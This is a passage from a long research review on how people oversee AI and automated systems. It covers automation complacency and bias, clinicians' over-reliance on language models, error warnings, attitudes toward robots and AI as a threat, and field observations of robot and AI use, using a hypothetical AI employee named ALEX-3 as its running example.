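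The evidence for the gap in detection is only moderate. The reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on working with a robot and one on visual inspection. Students may have chosen the study that appealed to them, so the groups could have differed from the start.

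Even with the lapse, Panda and a student together found about 94 of the 96 defects (91 + 3.3), assuming that students left Panda's correct marks alone, while students working by themselves found about 80%. But if the students who followed Panda had searched as well as those who worked alone, they would have missed 0.8 defects on average instead of 1.7.

### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that students kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed. They compare this with an experiment by Manzey and others in which people opened the information they needed to detect an automated assistant's error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. In a study by Sarter and others, most pilots looked at the display that showed the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The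 circuit-board experiment didn't measure attention, so "looking without seeing" is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a log showing that a manager opened every sheet of ALEX-3's budget would be weak evidence that the manager would have noticed a wrong total.

Social loafing could explain the lapse, since the students shared the task with Panda. Learned confidence could also explain it, since they had seen Panda mark 72 defects correctly and miss none. From that record, a student could reasonably have estimated Panda's miss rate at below about 4%, but in the last 80 pictures the rate was 21%. Students got no feedback, so they could learn of a miss only by finding it, and anyone who overlooked one had no reason to become more careful.

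The experiment can't separate these causes because everyone who followed Panda both shared the task with it and saw its good record. The theory of social loafing can't separate them either, because it predicts that people loaf more when a partner performs well. A simpler possible cause is that people who rarely find a defect need stronger evidence before they flag one, whether or not they have a partner. Students working alone had a defect to mark in about one picture in four, while those following Panda had nothing to add in the first 240 pictures.

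Group feeling is a less likely cause. The students never communicated with Panda, and a partition separated them from it. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unlikely to create a strong sense of being a team, and they didn't ask the students whether they felt like part of one.

Two related experiments described by Cymek and colleagues also fit an explanation based on the partner's record. When two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, the second person checked less often over time if the first made almost no mistakes, and so missed more defects. In the other experiment, by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people worked alone or with a human or robot partner to fill gift bags with cotton balls. With a partner, they shared a goal and an evaluation, but they filled as many bags as they did alone and made no more mistakes, though they tended to report less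 effort with the robot. Because the task didn't involve checking, this is only weak evidence that being on a team has little effect by itself.

### Automation complacency and automation bias

Studies of how people operate machines found similar lapses in the 1990s with automated systems that nobody had introduced as teammates. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. For some people, the routine caught a consistently high or consistently low share of malfunctions. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every 10 minutes.

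After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed, which the researchers called complacency. When people had no task except monitoring, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how the routine's reliability varied. So complacency depended both on having other work to do and on the routine behaving consistently. Experiments in which people only check may therefore underestimate how much a busy manager would miss.

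Automation bias is the related tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error it can cause. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

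In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students performed a flight simulation with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid still improved performance overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 without it.

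These students underestimated the aid, which announced 94% of events. Their average estimate was 81%. People can therefore rely on a machine to watch for events even when they believe it misses almost one in five. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44). They answered the questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their mistakes, but the result suggests that people can feel they share responsibility with a display that has no name, face or job title.

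Skitka's second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, in which both partners were responsible for monitoring. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The partner also had multiplication problems to solve, so a reviewer with no other work might do better. Still, a firm that sends ALEX-3's drafts to a second reviewer shouldn't assume that this reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

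### Doctors using language models

Recent medical experiments have studied similar errors in professionals who use AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. Because the comparison group received good advice, the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and can't show how much of it came from over-reliance.

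Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording answers before and after the AI gave its own. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions and then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

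In 48 cases a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A citation can make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. Apparent support was usually a good sign, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others. But Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so an especially convincing wrong answer could have both made the citations look more supportive and changed the physician's mind.

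Explanations may not stop people from following wrong AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Tedious work may make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues studied how people used two answers suggested by an AI and found that those doing tedious tasks treated a suggestion as a shortcut instead of verifying it. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

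### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out whether group feeling reduces checking, researchers would need to keep the machine's record and the order of work the same for everyone and vary only the group tie. The circuit-board task would suit this well. All participants would inspect the same boards after Panda, with the same marks and the same five misses, and earn the same payment for each defect they found. The researchers would randomly tell some participants that Panda was on their team and others that it was on another team, with the teams labelled only by colour. Neither Panda's record nor the fact that it had searched first could then explain a difference between the groups.

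Two further comparisons would measure the rival explanations in the same task.

| What varies | What stays the same | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Panda's team: the participant's own or another | Its marks, its record and the order of work | Group feeling: people find fewer of the defects their own team's robot missed |
| Panda's early record: perfect, or with misses that the researchers point out | Its team, the order of work and the final boards | Learned confidence: people find fewer defects after a perfect record |
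| Whether people believe Panda has already searched | The boards, with no marks and no information about its record | Shared work: people who believe it has searched find fewer defects from the first board |

Researchers should also ask participants how many defects they think Panda missed, in case the label works by making the robot seem more competent.

If a team tie caused a third of the gap that Cymek and colleagues found, such an experiment would need about 270 people on each team for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Planting more misses would give a more precise score for each person, but it would also make Panda look unreliable.

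Wiles and colleagues have come closest to this design, although their descriptions of the tool and of ALEX-3 differed in more than the label. Steain and colleagues varied both group and accuracy in the shell game, but their result was ambiguous. Cymek and colleagues used the right kind of task, with errors that a machine had missed, but didn't vary the group tie.

So far, the effects of working after a machine look larger than the effect of a label. Detection fell by about 38 percentage points on the unannounced events in Skitka's first experiment and by 19 points on the circuit boards. The "AI employee" label lowered it by only 7 points, even at org-chart firms. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a firm that only replaced "employee" with "tool" would probably still have most of the problem.

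### Warning people that the AI may be wrong

Firms can also warn reviewers about an AI's errors without changing what they call the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians and classified images of cells as positive or negative depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for the first 60 images. It was wrong on all 10 images with one mix of colours and right on the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

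The table shows how often people misclassified images with that mix. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read about errors | With the AI's advice | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second, 198 people online | Nothing | about 30% | about 28% |
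| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 14% |
| Third, 243 people online | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who read nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted images. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference when they directly compared a message stressing errors with one stressing accuracy (p = .997), so this comparison doesn't support their conclusion that stressing errors works better.

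The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment, but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. Once the advice stopped, people who had read the warning did about as well as people who had never had the AI, and people who had used the AI without reading the warning did worse. The two groups who had used the AI didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that the warning had a delayed benefit.

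In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had the AI said they had noticed errors. On average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed many of its wrong recommendations, so a warning that only gives the error rate may add little. In the first experiment, the warnings didn't make people reject more correct recommendations, but most of those images were so easy that under-reliance was unlikely to appear.

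Skitka also tested warnings in the second flight experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. When the aid doesn't mention an event, people have no instruction to check. Similar training might lead a manager to question an odd figure in ALEX-3's budget, but not to notice that a line is missing.

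## Experiments and surveys on AI as a rival or threat

Even without a warning, a manager who sees ALEX-3 as a rival has a reason to doubt it, and might read its budgets more closely than a manager who sees it as a colleague. Researchers have measured how threatening people find robots and AI, and what makes them seem more threatening. But these studies have mostly recorded people's opinions, not what they do with a machine's work.

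### Threats to jobs and threats to human uniqueness

Intergroup threat theory distinguishes realistic threats, such as those to jobs, safety or resources, from symbolic ones. Researchers who study robots have adopted this distinction, but they call symbolic threats "identity threats" because human uniqueness seems to be at stake.

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski et al., 2016) measured both kinds of threat among 311 Americans who watched a four-minute video made to look like a documentary. Each viewer saw an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes built to look like its engineer, or NAO, a smaller and plainly mechanical robot. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis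 and chess, while others heard only that the robots could do these tasks.

Viewers then rated how much robots in general threatened people (on scales from 1 to 7) and their own support for robotics research (on a scale from 1 to 10).

| | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| NAO, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
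| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

When viewers were told that the robots could outperform humans, they rated the android about half a standard deviation higher than NAO on both kinds of threat. Without that information, the robot's appearance made no significant difference. Superior ability didn't make NAO more threatening, although the researchers had expected it to be threatening by itself. The combination of appearance and ability explained only about 2% of the variation in each threat rating.

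Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten propose in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* that humanlike robots may be more disturbing because people want their group to be distinct, and a robot that closely resembles a human blurs the boundary. If so, firms that give software a human name and face to make it welcome could make people less comfortable with it. However, Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied only the robot's appearance, and ALEX-3 has no visible form. Its fluent language might also blur the boundary, but their experiment couldn't test this because both robots had the same voice.

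The two kinds of threat are also hard to separate in practice, since people who felt one usually felt the other (a correlation of 0.65). Opposition to robotics research was more strongly correlated with realistic threat than with identity threat.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They described the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater realistic threat (to jobs, safety and resources) and a greater identity threat (to human distinctiveness). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and opposed robotics research more. Both kinds of perceived threat helped to account for these attitudes statistically, and realistic threat was often the more important.

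This experiment is the closest to an overseer's concerns, because a machine that can ignore commands is harder to stop. Its result is also the easiest to explain without group attitudes, since someone who worries that a robot may disobey could be making a sensible judgement about control without seeing robots as an outgroup.

A milder kind of autonomy has had less effect, although on a different measure. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, had 163 German students read about a home robot called VIVA, which either played music when told to or suggested it after its owner mentioned wanting to relax. Greater autonomy didn't change how far students held positive and negative views of the robot at the same time. Students did report feeling more torn about the autonomous version, but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for how comfortable each student was with technology.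 Perhaps people mind a machine that takes the initiative much less than one that can refuse an order, but an experiment would have to vary the two separately to test this.

### AI and identification with humankind

An outgroup can make people more aware of their own group. If AI does this, dealing with it should lead people to identify more with humanity as a whole, and so to place AI more firmly outside that group.

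Psychologists surveyed Chinese adults in 2020 and 2021 to test whether contact with AI is linked to identification with humankind. They measured how often people used AI products separately from "AI experience", meaning use that requires some understanding of the technology. Among 806 people, those with more AI experience identified more strongly with humankind (a correlation of 0.30, or about 9% of the variation). The link remained among 981 people after the researchers controlled for age, education and the belief that AI will replace almost all jobs. But more frequent use of AI products often went with slightly weaker identification, so the surveys don't support the claim that contact with AI in general strengthens people's identification with humankind.

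They also can't show that experience with AI causes the feeling. People with a cosmopolitan outlook may seek out new technology, or a university education may encourage both. Controlling for education helps rule out the second explanation but not the first. The scoring is also a problem, because the researchers subtracted each person's identification with Chinese people from their identification with all humans. People could therefore score higher just by identifying less with Chinese people.

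In a smaller comparison between countries, the researchers used the plain score for identification with humankind and found a correlation of 0.36 among 90 Chinese participants and 0.71 among 87 Americans. A correlation of 0.71 is unusually high for two such different things, and people who tick high numbers on every question could have produced part of it. To show cause and effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to encounter AI, or at least to be reminded of it.

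### Whether robot workers make human groups seem more alike

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) ran experiments to test whether thinking about robots makes people less prejudiced against human outgroups. They reasoned that differences of race or religion may seem smaller next to the difference between a person and a machine, so thinking about robots should make people feel closer to all humans, which the researchers call panhumanism.

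| Study | People | Reminder of robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | None; the researchers measured anxiety about robots | People more anxious about robots were less prejudiced |
| 2 | 323 | An article saying that robots are taking jobs, not that they are a fad | Slightly less prejudice (about 0.2 standard deviations) |
| 3 | 599 | Rating a robot as a possible son- or daughter-in-law, doctor or leader | Ratings of human outgroups rose by 7.7 points out of 100 |
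| 4 | 729 | Robot workers in an imagined community | The gap in bonuses between White and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 5 | 583 | Writing an essay about the robot workforce | No overall change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Reading that robots may soon marry people and run for office | Ratings of human outgroups rose by 5.2 points out of 100 |

Across the studies, the average reduction in prejudice was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Study 6 was a partial replication of Study 3 by the same team. It used the same outcome measure with a different reminder and again found an improvement.

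Several results have simpler explanations than panhumanism. In Study 3, people who had just considered a robot as a spouse for their child may have rated any human more generously by comparison. In Study 6, people read instructions to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer.

The statistical method in Study 1 can make fear of robots and fear of immigrants look like alternatives even when the same people have both. Before running their regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average response from that person's answers. Suppose Ana rates her anxiety about robots at 6 and about immigrants at 5, while Ben rates his at 2 and 1. Ana is more anxious about both, but after the subtraction each of them scores +0.5 for robots and −0.5 for immigrants. The adjusted scores still show which group worries each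 person more, but the link between the two anxieties has disappeared.

In Study 4, participants acted as treasurer and divided $3,000 in imaginary bonuses among workers shown in photographs. This is better evidence because participants made choices about individual people. The estimate of how much the gap narrowed is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about $0.60 to $6.15 on an average bonus of $100. The gap between White and Asian workers didn't narrow significantly.

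In Study 5, the clearest setback, people who wrote about robots put about one more of the 12 human groups in the same box as themselves, but they were no less prejudiced than people who wrote about breakfast or a time they felt anxious. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the sorting task distracted people from the essay, or that the result was an accident of sampling. They also report an indirect reduction in prejudice through panhumanism, measured here by how many groups people put in their own box. But less prejudiced people would include more groups anyway, so this doesn't make up for the lack of an overall effect.

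*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020), which reports 12 studies with 31,581 people, found the opposite pattern. In American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017, people who were more worried about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who dislike change may worry about both automation and immigration. But the last study, an experiment, found that automation may lead people to discriminate more against immigrants when deciding on layoffs.

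Seeing robots as a threat may also make people less kind to other humans. In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024), people who saw robots as more of a threat were less inclined to help others, mainly people outside their own group. Jackson's team itself found that, across 37 countries, explicit prejudice grew more where automation advanced fastest, partly because unemployment rose.

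The results may conflict because the experiments differed in whether people had to compete for jobs. In the treasurer's imagined community, everybody had a job, and the robots lived and worked beside the humans. In a layoff, one person keeps a job because another loses it. Robots may unite people who are not competing for jobs and divide them when work is scarce, much as Sherif's older theory of group conflict would predict. Jackson and colleagues make the related suggestion that it matters whether people think of robots as a social group or as an economic change.

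The important question for oversight is how people treat an AI when they unite against it. A team that feels more united against ALEX-3 might listen sooner to a junior colleague who doubts its figures, but it might also side with that colleague when ALEX-3 is right. These studies support neither prediction because they measured attitudes to other people.

### Rejecting algorithms, preferring them, and favouring human work

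*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, finds that people neither uniformly distrust algorithms nor uniformly defer to them.

The best-known evidence of distrust is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when it forecast better than a human. Disappointment in a machine they expected to be near-perfect fits this result better than outgroup bias, which should have made people reject the algorithm before they saw any forecasts.

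Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in 2019. In some tasks, people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. If they had a general bias against machines as outsiders, they would be expected to give it less weight. People may simply believe that algorithms are good at numerical estimates, which is true for many tasks.

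A group explanation is more plausible when the alternative to AI is a human opponent. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* describes an experiment in which 284 people earned money for checking political facts and could choose where to get help. They preferred AI to people from the other party by 0.47 standard deviations, although they recognised that the two were equally competent. AI may benefit from belonging to neither party. But participants also preferred AI to people from their own party, by 0.23 standard deviations. Party loyalty can't explain that preference, so part of AI's appeal must have another source, perhaps an impression that it is neutral.

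People can favour human work without rejecting a machine's. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, asked people to judge advertising and campaign messages written by human experts, generative AI or both. People thought more highly of a message when told that a human expert had written it, but no less of it when told that AI had been involved. This resembles the common pattern of favouring one's own group without being hostile to others. It could also come from respect for expertise or effort, since the label described the human as an expert. A study could test this by describing some of the human writers as beginners. If the label still improved opinions of their work, shared humanity would be a better explanation.

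A manager who favours human work will tend to pick a human's draft over one from ALEX-3. When every draft comes from ALEX-3, the manager has no human work to favour and might treat ALEX-3's work quite fairly.

Evidence also suggests that people treat AI differently from human outgroups. *Substratism* reports five studies with 2,129 people on the tendency to give AIs less moral value because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. This tendency was associated with seeing AI as a threat, but had little or no association with other prejudices. A general readiness to look down on outsiders would have produced a stronger link. Researchers therefore can't assume that findings about prejudice between humans apply to AI.

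Rejecting AI is also not always a mistake. Irlenbusch notes that people may refuse to use a system on principle, out of concern for dignity or for their own control over a decision. They may accept slightly worse decisions in return. An experiment that counts only correct answers would record this as under-reliance.

### A trial on hiring AI or human workers

*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026), a trial registered in January 2026, aims to measure how strong these preferences are. Participants act as employers and divide tasks between two workers. One worker is always a human from the participant's own group. The other is a human from the same group, a human from another group, an AI that shares the participant's group or an AI that doesn't. The researchers plan to recruit 300 people for a version based on US political parties and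 300 for one based on a preference for Klee or Kandinsky, the painters in Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys. The AI workers are models that lean towards one party or express a preference for one of the painters.

Each participant makes 22 decisions about each pair, and the money each worker earns per task changes from one decision to the next. Suppose a participant has 100 tasks to assign, the human earns 10 tokens per task and the AI earns 12. Assigning every task to the AI would bring in 1,200 tokens. Splitting the tasks evenly would bring in 1,100, so the participant would give up 100 tokens to give the human half the work. If the participant would give up only 60 tokens for this when the AI shares their group, then sharing a group lowers the amount they will give up by 40 tokens.

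This design improves on the studies of threat by putting real money at stake and by separating being an AI from being in another group. A weakness of the political version is that the two AIs are different models, and people may think one is better. The registration gives an end date of 31 December 2026 and reports no results. The study measures who gets the work, so even clear results would not show how well anyone checks it. An employer might hire an outgroup AI because it is cheap and then watch it closely.

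### Whether distrust becomes better oversight

In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke found that people feel their status is threatened when they work with a machine that does job-relevant tasks better than humans. This happened both in a laboratory experiment with 104 people and the robot NAO and in an online experiment with 589 people and a simulated AI. Contrary to expectations, people who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with the machine. Outperforming people makes a machine both threatening and useful, so people who are worried about it may use it more than people who aren't.

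Frightening circumstances don't guarantee caution either. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes experiments in which people identified threats in a simulation and decided whether to fire missiles. In the second, a robot disagreed with them at random, and they reversed their identification in 67% of those cases. Their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. It would have fallen to about 45% if they had reversed 67% of their answers regardless of which were right, so there is no sign that they held on to their correct answers. The prospect of killing someone by mistake wasn't enough to make them resist a machine's bad advice, though the experiment doesn't show how people treat an AI that they see as a rival.

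If distrust affects checking, it could make people more willing to flag errors or make them read more carefully. For example, suppose a budget has 10 wrong lines and 90 correct ones. A calm manager flags 5 of the wrong lines and 3 of the correct ones, while a manager who feels threatened flags 7 wrong lines and 9 correct ones. The threatened manager finds two more errors but is no better at telling wrong lines from correct ones (d′ is about 1.8 for both), only more willing to flag them. This is worthwhile if missing an error does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. A manager who read more carefully could find more errors without the extra false alarms.

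The experiments by Yogeeswaran's and Złotowski's teams can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants gave opinions about robots and had no work to check. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2026) came a little closer. They showed 138 people a short video, supposedly made by an AI or by a human, that was either flawless or contained errors, and measured both kinds of threat. But the outcome they studied was whether people intended to use AI tools. The same videos could be used to study oversight if participants also had to point out the errors.

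Opinion polls are similarly limited because they can show how common a sense of threat is, but not what people do when they supervise a system. People can worry about AI in general without changing their view of a particular program they know. Managers who fear for their jobs when their leaders call AI a colleague may fear the leaders' plans more than the software.

A direct test would present the same AI as a competitor to some reviewers and as an assistant to others, and plant errors in its work. If the researchers say that the AI will replace the reviewers unless it makes enough mistakes, the reviewers would probably flag more lines to protect their jobs, whether or not the lines were wrong and even if they didn't see the AI as an outgroup. To reduce this problem, the researchers could tell accountants that the AI is replacing accountants at other firms, and pay everyone the same for accurate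 reviews.

Such a test should also account for sabotage. A reviewer who wants ALEX-3 to fail may notice an error and deliberately leave it in if the AI will be blamed. Researchers could detect this by paying reviewers afterwards for a confidential list of every error they noticed, and comparing it with the errors they corrected. They could also vary whose name goes on the finished budget to test whether reviewers leave in more known errors when only the AI would be blamed.

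## Observations of people working with deployed AI and robots

People who work with the same robot or AI for months have more time than laboratory participants to grow loyal to it or resent it, and their mistakes have real consequences. But outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely control what people hear about a machine or plant errors in its work. Researchers did not measure whether people saw the machine as part of their group in any of the cases below, so any role for group feeling is an inference from what people said or did.

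### Bomb-disposal operators and their robots

Soldiers who defuse bombs are the best-known example of workers becoming attached to a machine. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel, 22 of them men, with an average of 13 years' service. They used remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives from a safe distance.

When Carpenter asked bomb-disposal robot operators to define a robot, all of them called it a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Many also gave their robots names, such as Fido and Elly. Elly's operator, whom Carpenter calls Brady, would coax the robot with "C'mon honey" while it pulled a bomb apart. Another man said robots "almost become like a team member", but that losing one was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded. Carpenter found that operators always used humour when they gave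 a robot something like the status of a teammate.

She also asked operators about decisions to put a robot in danger, and concluded from their accounts that the risk of losing it did not affect those decisions. One said, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable." Brady answered "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, and his team had spares, but after four months with one robot he didn't want to learn the quirks of another. A manager might keep ALEX-3 for the same reason, without feeling any loyalty to it.

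Other signs of affection also had practical causes. Fido's operator kept it clean and charged because, if something happened to it, he would have to approach the next bomb himself. That interdependence would give anyone a reason to look after a machine. Some operators described the robot as an extension of their own bodies, which is different from seeing it as a teammate. Fondness didn't make them trust the robots blindly. They complained that the machines lost radio contact or suddenly spun in circles, and one said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was mostly anger and frustration.

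The interviews are weak evidence about what operators did, because Carpenter couldn't watch them on missions. Soldiers trained to protect human life may not notice or admit that they hesitated over a machine. Even if a random sample of 23 operators had all acted without hesitation, as many as 12% of all operators might still hesitate. The operators also usually described choosing between risking a robot and risking a person, which is an easy choice. Because people steered these robots, operators had few machine decisions to check or overrule.

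Popular accounts have made the finding sound stronger. Armstrong's university press release, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, reported that soldiers said attachment had no effect on their performance, but its title came from Carpenter's worry about what might happen, especially as robots come to look more like people or animals. Carpenter also told Armstrong that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making", which goes beyond what the interviews showed. *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (PBS NewsHour, 2013) presented the possible effect as Carpenter's conclusion, left out the soldiers' denial, and added a Reddit user's story about a robot that received a 21-gun salute. The Christian Science Monitor also reported such salutes, and Purple Hearts for robots, alongside the interviews. Soldiers may well have held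 these ceremonies, but a funeral for a robot destroyed by a bomb is poor evidence that soldiers are reluctant to put robots at risk, because someone had still sent that robot to the bomb.

### What online communities mean by human control

Bomb-disposal operators know they are in control because they operate the robot directly, but people who use software agents have to work out what control means when the agent chooses its own steps. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, studied how two Reddit communities discussed this in their first days. r/openclaw is about OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own equipment, and r/moltbook is about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch.

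Both communities became active on 30 January 2026, and the researchers collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments up to 6 February. They grouped these into 698 threads and sorted the threads into three topics using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear together. One analyst then matched each topic to a theme related to oversight, based on its most common words and typical threads.

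| Theme | r/openclaw | r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 55% | 20% |
| Delegating tasks | 35% | 1% |
| Reliability | 11% | 79% |

The communities differed by 0.42 on a scale from 0 (the same mix of themes) to 1 (no overlap). Shi and DiFranzo conclude that both talk about human control but mean different things by it. In r/openclaw, it means limits on what an agent can do, such as permissions, spending caps and ways to undo a mistake. In r/moltbook, it is more about legitimacy, including who is responsible for what an agent writes and whether anyone should treat the agent as a social being. Two managers who both told a survey that they wanted "human control" of ALEX-3 could disagree in the same way. One might want to stop it from changing the accounts without approval, while the other might object to its name appearing on a report.

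The distinction is plausible, but the percentages support it only weakly. The most common words in the topic that seems to dominate r/moltbook include "agent", "human", "moltbook" and "post", but none that clearly concern reliability or legitimacy. The product names are also among the top words, so the model may have separated the communities partly by which product they were discussing. A second, independent analyst could show whether the themes depend on one person's judgement.

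Shi and DiFranzo didn't study whether members saw agents as colleagues or outsiders, so it is only speculation that a site where agents talk and people watch might encourage a sense of "us" and "them". The posts show what people expected of oversight, but not whether they checked what their agents did.

### Teaching employees to see AI as a "thought partner"

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which Microsoft researchers tried to change how people at work think of an AI. They ran it during a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Everyone worked in pairs at first and had access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

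Each pair had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. The morning group could work however they liked. The afternoon group had to follow a joint-use protocol, in which they met by video, discussed the plan, and asked Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

Each employee then worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Before this task, the morning group received standard training in Copilot's features. The afternoon group received "partnership training", which taught them to think of AI as a "thought partner", similar to a "smart intern", rather than a search engine that answers one question at a time. They also practised giving AI background information, asking follow-up questions and redirecting it.

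| | Morning: free use, standard training | Afternoon: joint-use protocol, partnership training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that submitted a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Individuals who submitted a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response (out of 20) | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Responses with a perfect score | 76 | 67 |

Pairs who had to follow the protocol produced fewer plans, and those plans scored about 5 points lower (95% interval 3.2 to 6.7). Part of the gap may come from the grading, because the language model that graded the plans favoured longer documents. Allowing for length reduced the gap to 3.3 points. The time of day could also have mattered. Many people never managed to follow the protocol. Of the 165 whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 couldn't meet their partner and only 37 used Copilot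 jointly as intended. The result is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of imposing this protocol than about the value of using AI together.

The experiment doesn't show that the reframing helped. The partnership training made no significant difference to the average score (p = .22), though more than two-thirds of the responses received full marks, which left little room for improvement. Farach and colleagues then compared the share of responses that were perfect, which was 77% after partnership training and 62% after standard training. But they chose this measure after seeing the scores, and it leaves out everyone who submitted nothing. Of all 194 people in each group, 35% produced a perfect response after partnership training and 39% after standard training.

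The training's wording came fairly close to a teammate frame, since a partner and an intern are both people one works with. "Smart intern" is particularly close to ALEX-3's position as a direct report. But the training gave employees no team name or shared result with Copilot, and managers expect to check an intern's work. The training also taught new habits, such as asking follow-up questions, that could improve a document regardless of what people call the AI.

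The new frame may not have changed how employees saw Copilot, either. Their agreement with statements about AI as a thought partner rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.08 after standard training, but the difference was not significant. Farach and colleagues didn't plant errors in Copilot's drafts or count how many errors employees corrected, so the experiment can't show whether seeing AI as a partner makes people check it less.

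### Protests over the retirement of GPT-4o

Some people become attached to an AI without any training or company label to encourage it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

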